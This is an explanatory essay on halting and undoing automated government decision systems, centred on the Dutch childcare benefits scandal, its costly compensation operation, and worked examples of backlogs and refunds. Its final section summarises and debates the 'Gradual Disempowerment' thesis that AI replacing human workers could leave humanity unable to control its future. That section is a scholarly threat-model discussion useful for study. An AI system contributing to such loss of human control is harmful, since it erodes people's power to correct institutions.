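HMRC's child benefit scheme had no senior official in charge, and in Australia another 45 cancellations of jobseekers' payments went through despite a pause. An agency can name one official in advance who has the authority to stop a system, and write down what will trigger a stop. For example, it might halt new suspensions if more than a fifth of the last 200 turn out to be wrong.

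Whether an agency can safely switch off software depends on what the software does. If it only picks people to investigate, the agency can switch it off without anyone losing money. If it calculates payments, switching it off may leave people with nothing. If it allocates donor livers, surgeons would need an older allocation rule ready to use, because a liver must be transplanted quickly.

For most benefits, the safest default is to keep paying. Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims a month for £400 each, and 8% of the claimants are not entitled. If the office pays everyone until somebody can check the claims, it overpays £320,000 a month, whereas paying nobody would withhold £3.68 million a month from 9,200 people who are entitled to it.

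### How a backlog grows

Suppose that software decided 9,000 of those 10,000 claims each month and 20 caseworkers decided the rest, 50 each. The office switches the software off and starts recruiting.

| Months after the stop | Caseworkers | Decisions per month | Backlog at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 20 | 1,000 | 27,000 |
| 4 to 6 | 110 | 5,500 | 40,500 |
| 7 to 9 | 200 | 10,000 | 40,500 |
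| 10 to 12 | 250 | 12,500 | 33,000 |

By the seventh month the office has ten times its original staff and keeps up with new claims, but the backlog still equals four months' work. After the first year, 250 caseworkers would need 13 more months to clear the backlog. Another assumption in the table is that the office can find 230 recruits who work as fast as experienced staff from their first day.

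An agency can avoid much of this by stopping only the part that does harm, such as the program's decisions about people with two employers. It also helps if staff decide some ordinary claims by hand all the time, so that somebody still knows how and can train the recruits.

### What leads agencies to stop

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) examined 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. The most common reason was that the agency itself doubted the system worked well enough. Protest, press investigations and legal action, often in combination, also contributed to many of the decisions.

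Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 cases in which organisations, including private companies, gave up an algorithm because of actual or possible harm. They found a common sequence in which somebody discovers a harm, works out its cause and publicises it. The critics and the organisation then argue about it, the organisation decides what to do, and the system ends. The steps can repeat, and a campaign can stall at any of them. The parents in Gothenburg had trouble working out the cause because the city would not release its code.

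Both studies covered only systems that ended, so they can't show how those systems differed from ones that survived similar criticism. They suggest that an agency's own tests matter as much as outside pressure. Amsterdam's fraud model fits this pattern, since the city dropped it after a disappointing pilot. It was also easy to stop, because caseworkers were still doing the same job as the model.

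### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive an allowance towards the cost of childcare and pay the rest themselves. The tax authority used to pay the allowance first and check entitlement later, much like the safe default described above. Its treatment of parents who failed the check became one of the worst scandals in Dutch public administration.

The tax authority read the law as all or nothing. A parent who could not show that she had paid her whole share of the cost was entitled to nothing for that year. If a nursery charged €12,000 and the allowance covered 90% of this, a parent who paid only €1,100 of her €1,200 share was entitled to none of the allowance.

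| | Allowance she may keep | Amount she must repay |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the €11,900 the nursery received | €10,710 | €90 |
| All or nothing | €0 | €10,800 |

A €100 shortfall has cost her €10,800. The law had no hardship clause, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the strict reading of the law until October 2019.

Officials made this rule far more destructive. After newspapers and broadcasters reported in 2013 that a gang had used Bulgarian migrants to claim allowances, parliament demanded tougher checks. The tax authority set up a team to look for fraud at childcare agencies. The team treated all the parents who used a suspect agency as a group and assumed, without good evidence, that 80% of them were fraudulent. At one childminding agency in Eindhoven, visits to 16 childminders found no evidence of fraud, but officials still classified 317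 of the agency's clients as fraudsters. Almost all of these parents had dual nationality. Officials also labelled many debtors as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

Software played a smaller part. From 2013 a risk model scored applications, and an official checked those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model counted not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and the official was not told why a score was high. Without that information, the official could hardly catch the model's mistakes. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has since ruled on 31 individual complaints about the affair and found unlawful discrimination in 28. These parents chose to complain, so the proportion is weak evidence about other affected parents.

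Switching off the model would have spared some parents a check, but it would not have changed the repayment rule or the fraud team's methods. The affair therefore fits the institutional view better than the view that software was to blame. Human judgement did not protect parents either, since officials made the group accusations themselves.

In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned that the authority was acting wrongly, and the National Ombudsman recommended compensation for the parents in the Eindhoven case, but neither changed the policy. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the cabinet resigned a month later. Palmen is now the junior minister responsible for repairing the damage.

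### Six years of recovery

Parents had until the end of 2023 to apply for compensation. Each application got a quick first test. Unless the parent declined, a caseworker then did a full assessment, going through the records year by year and listening to the parent's account. The figures below are for the end of 2025 and come from *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026), a progress report to parliament.

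| | |
|---|---|
| Parents who applied | 69,577 |
| Parents recognised as harmed | 43,753 |
| Average award after assessment | €40,418 |
| Objections received | 19,903 |
| Objections not yet settled | 8,703 |
| Penalties paid for late decisions | €59 million |
| Total budget | €11.3 billion |

News reports often say there were about 26,000 victim families, but the government has now recognised far more. The budget is still rising, and NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* puts it at close to €12 billion.

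The awards in the table add up to less than €1.8 billion, under a sixth of the budget. The rest goes on further damages, payments to children and former partners, help with debts, support from local councils, and the organisation itself, which had the equivalent of 1,889 full-time staff. Even so, it could not find enough senior lawyers. It brought in a team from an outside firm to handle objections, but this saved no time because of computer problems and poor handovers.

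Parents can claim a penalty when a decision is late, and they have filed more than 52,000 notices to do so. Each notice needs its own decision, which takes up more staff. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. A lower court declined to follow that conclusion and imposed penalties, according to a news item of 27 July listed by Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), a foundation that helps parents claim damages.

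The longest delays affect parents who lost more than the ordinary award covers, such as a home, a job or their health. They could take their claims to a committee that worked out each person's actual loss. The committee gave about 550 opinions in 2025 and had about 9,000 parents waiting, so at that rate the last would have waited about 16 years. The government estimated 15 years, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026).

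In January 2025 an advisory committee recommended replacing this with two simpler routes that share one list of fixed amounts, according to a letter published by Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament. Parents either tell their story to SGH, which Princess Laurentien founded, or enter their losses on a government website. Four in five choose SGH, though it takes about three times as long to make an offer. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH completes about 300 claims a month and would need to complete at least 675 to finish by the end of 2027, the government's target. At the current rate, more than 5,600 parents would still be waiting after the 15 months that remain.

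People the government never listened to may reasonably prefer the slower route. But the government planned for 14,000 settlements through SGH in 2025 and reached just over 1,300, so it badly underestimated how long it takes to listen to them.

Local help is also behind schedule. According to IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*, young people in Amsterdam wait an average of 15 months for it.

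### Reversing decisions in bulk or one at a time

Australia cancelled every Robodebt based on income averaging, without checking who had owed money. The Dutch government assessed each parent's case. An invented example helps compare the money and time each method takes. An agency has taken £2,000 from each of 10,000 people, 3,000 of whom owed it. Reviewing a case costs £800, and the agency can review 250 a month.

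| | Refund everyone | Review each case |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | £20 million | £14 million |
| Cost of reviews | £0 | £8 million |
| Total cost | £20 million | £22 million |
| Refunded to people who owed the money | £6 million | £0 |
| Time until the last refund | About a month | 40 months |

Refunding everyone is cheaper here, even though £6 million goes to people who owed it. In general, bulk reversal costs less than individual reviews when the average overpayment per person (here 30% of £2,000, or £600) is less than the cost of a review. If the agency had taken £20,000 from each person, the average overpayment would be £6,000 and reviews would save a lot of money, but 7,000 people would still have to wait for their refunds.

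The example also does not account for reviewers' mistakes. In the Dutch operation, the quick first test missed about 14,740 parents whom caseworkers later found had been harmed, a third of everyone the government eventually recognised. Careful individual reviews take years, but fast ones can miss many of the people they are meant to help.

Bulk reversal also spares people from having to apply or prove anything, provided the agency's records show whom the error affected. Debts based on averaging were easy to identify, but the Dutch wrongs were more varied. To decide whether officials had been prejudiced against a parent, assessors looked at five things, including whether officials had stopped her allowance without considering her case and whether they had refused it over a trivial irregularity. Still, the government could probably have identified many of the all-or-nothing demands from its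 own records and refunded them straight away, leaving the harder questions for later.

It instead combined a fixed minimum with an individual calculation. Each recognised parent gets at least €30,000, and about 60% get only that minimum. For the parent who had to repay €10,800, the ordinary calculation would refund that sum and add 25% of it for financial loss, plus €500 for every half-year her problems lasted. After 12 years, the total would be €25,500, so she would get the minimum. Joop's opinion piece *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel* criticises fixed sums for treating two years of trouble like sixteen. The formula does count the years, but extra years often make no difference to the many parents on the minimum, so the criticism is fair in their case.

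A generous minimum also makes it expensive to recognise the wrong people. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises a June 2026 report by the newspaper NRC that the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents and ignored internal warnings about it. At €30,000 each, that would be at least €600 million. NRC relied on internal documents and seven people closely involved in the assessments.

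If the tax authority could not show that it had written to a parent before stopping her allowance, this could count in her favour. The authority had a database of letters sent and received, but assessors had not used it. Government auditors have since judged the database reliable. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), state secretary Palmen calls NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. She argues that the database shows only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied, and that only a complete reassessment of every parent could settle the matter. She refuses to order one, and nobody will have to pay money back.

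She is right not to reopen the cases. Parents who have already been falsely accused once should be able to rely on the government's decision. But she could have independent assessors examine a random sample of a few hundred files, with a guarantee that no award would change. The result would be rough, because a parent may qualify on several grounds at once, but it would help the next government that has to design such a scheme.

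The burden of proof shifts back to parents who want more than the fixed amounts. For an individual calculation, which the government opened this summer, a parent has to show that it is plausible that she suffered the loss because of the allowance, and that the amount she claims is plausible too. She may receive less than she would have under the fixed amounts. This is hard on someone who lost her papers when she lost her house, though a government can't reasonably pay very large claims without any evidence.

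The best order is probably to stop collecting the debts, refund in bulk whatever the records show was wrongly taken, offer fixed amounts for common losses, and calculate only large or unusual losses individually. The Dutch operation now comes close to this for further damages, but many parents waited years for it.

### Institutions that no longer need people

The Dutch recovery needed nearly 1,900 staff, and the hypothetical benefit office could not stop its software without hiring hundreds of people. An agency that has let its caseworkers go is therefore harder to correct. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a much broader version of this argument about artificial intelligence and whole societies.

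One argument is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and enforce its laws. If it treats them badly enough, they can strike, leave or refuse to carry out orders. Voting and the courts matter too, but on this view they work better when the state also depends on its citizens. As artificial intelligence becomes cheaper and better than people at this work, each institution has a reason to replace them and may lose out to others if it doesn't. The state could then draw its revenue from automated companies and run its offices without caseworkers. People would keep their formal rights but have less power to enforce them.

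This can happen without any machine seeking power. The economy, culture and the state influence one another, so when people lose influence over one, they find it harder to keep their influence over the others. For instance, companies that no longer need workers could spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them. The authors think this could eventually leave humanity permanently unable to control its future. They compare the situation to that of states that live on oil revenue and so have less need to keep their taxpayers content.

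One reply is that people keep their influence after they stop being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments take great care not to offend them. This is a good objection to any claim that rights depend entirely on labour. But pensioners live in states that still rely on their children's work and taxes, so their position doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone was needed.

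The same technology could also make institutions easier to correct. A claimant could use a language model to understand a decision and write her appeal, and an auditor could test a program on thousands of invented cases. These tools would help only if the agency had to answer the appeal and open its program to the auditor. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that having each system faithfully serve its own user would be enough, because an agency's system would then serve the agency.

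The Dutch affair weakens the argument in another way. The tax authority had plenty of human staff, and most of them carried out the policy. Palmen's warning had no effect, and neither did those of a colleague who handled objections and repeatedly told his supervisor that parents were being treated unfairly. Human staff are evidently a weak safeguard, but their warnings could later become public. The colleague wrote to parliament in 2019, and Palmen's warning came out the following year. If a program had applied the same rule, there would have been no such warnings to disclose.

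An agency could test the narrower claim by switching off its software for one week a year, while payments continue, and counting how many cases its staff can still decide. The prediction about humanity as a whole is far too broad to test with evidence from benefit offices.
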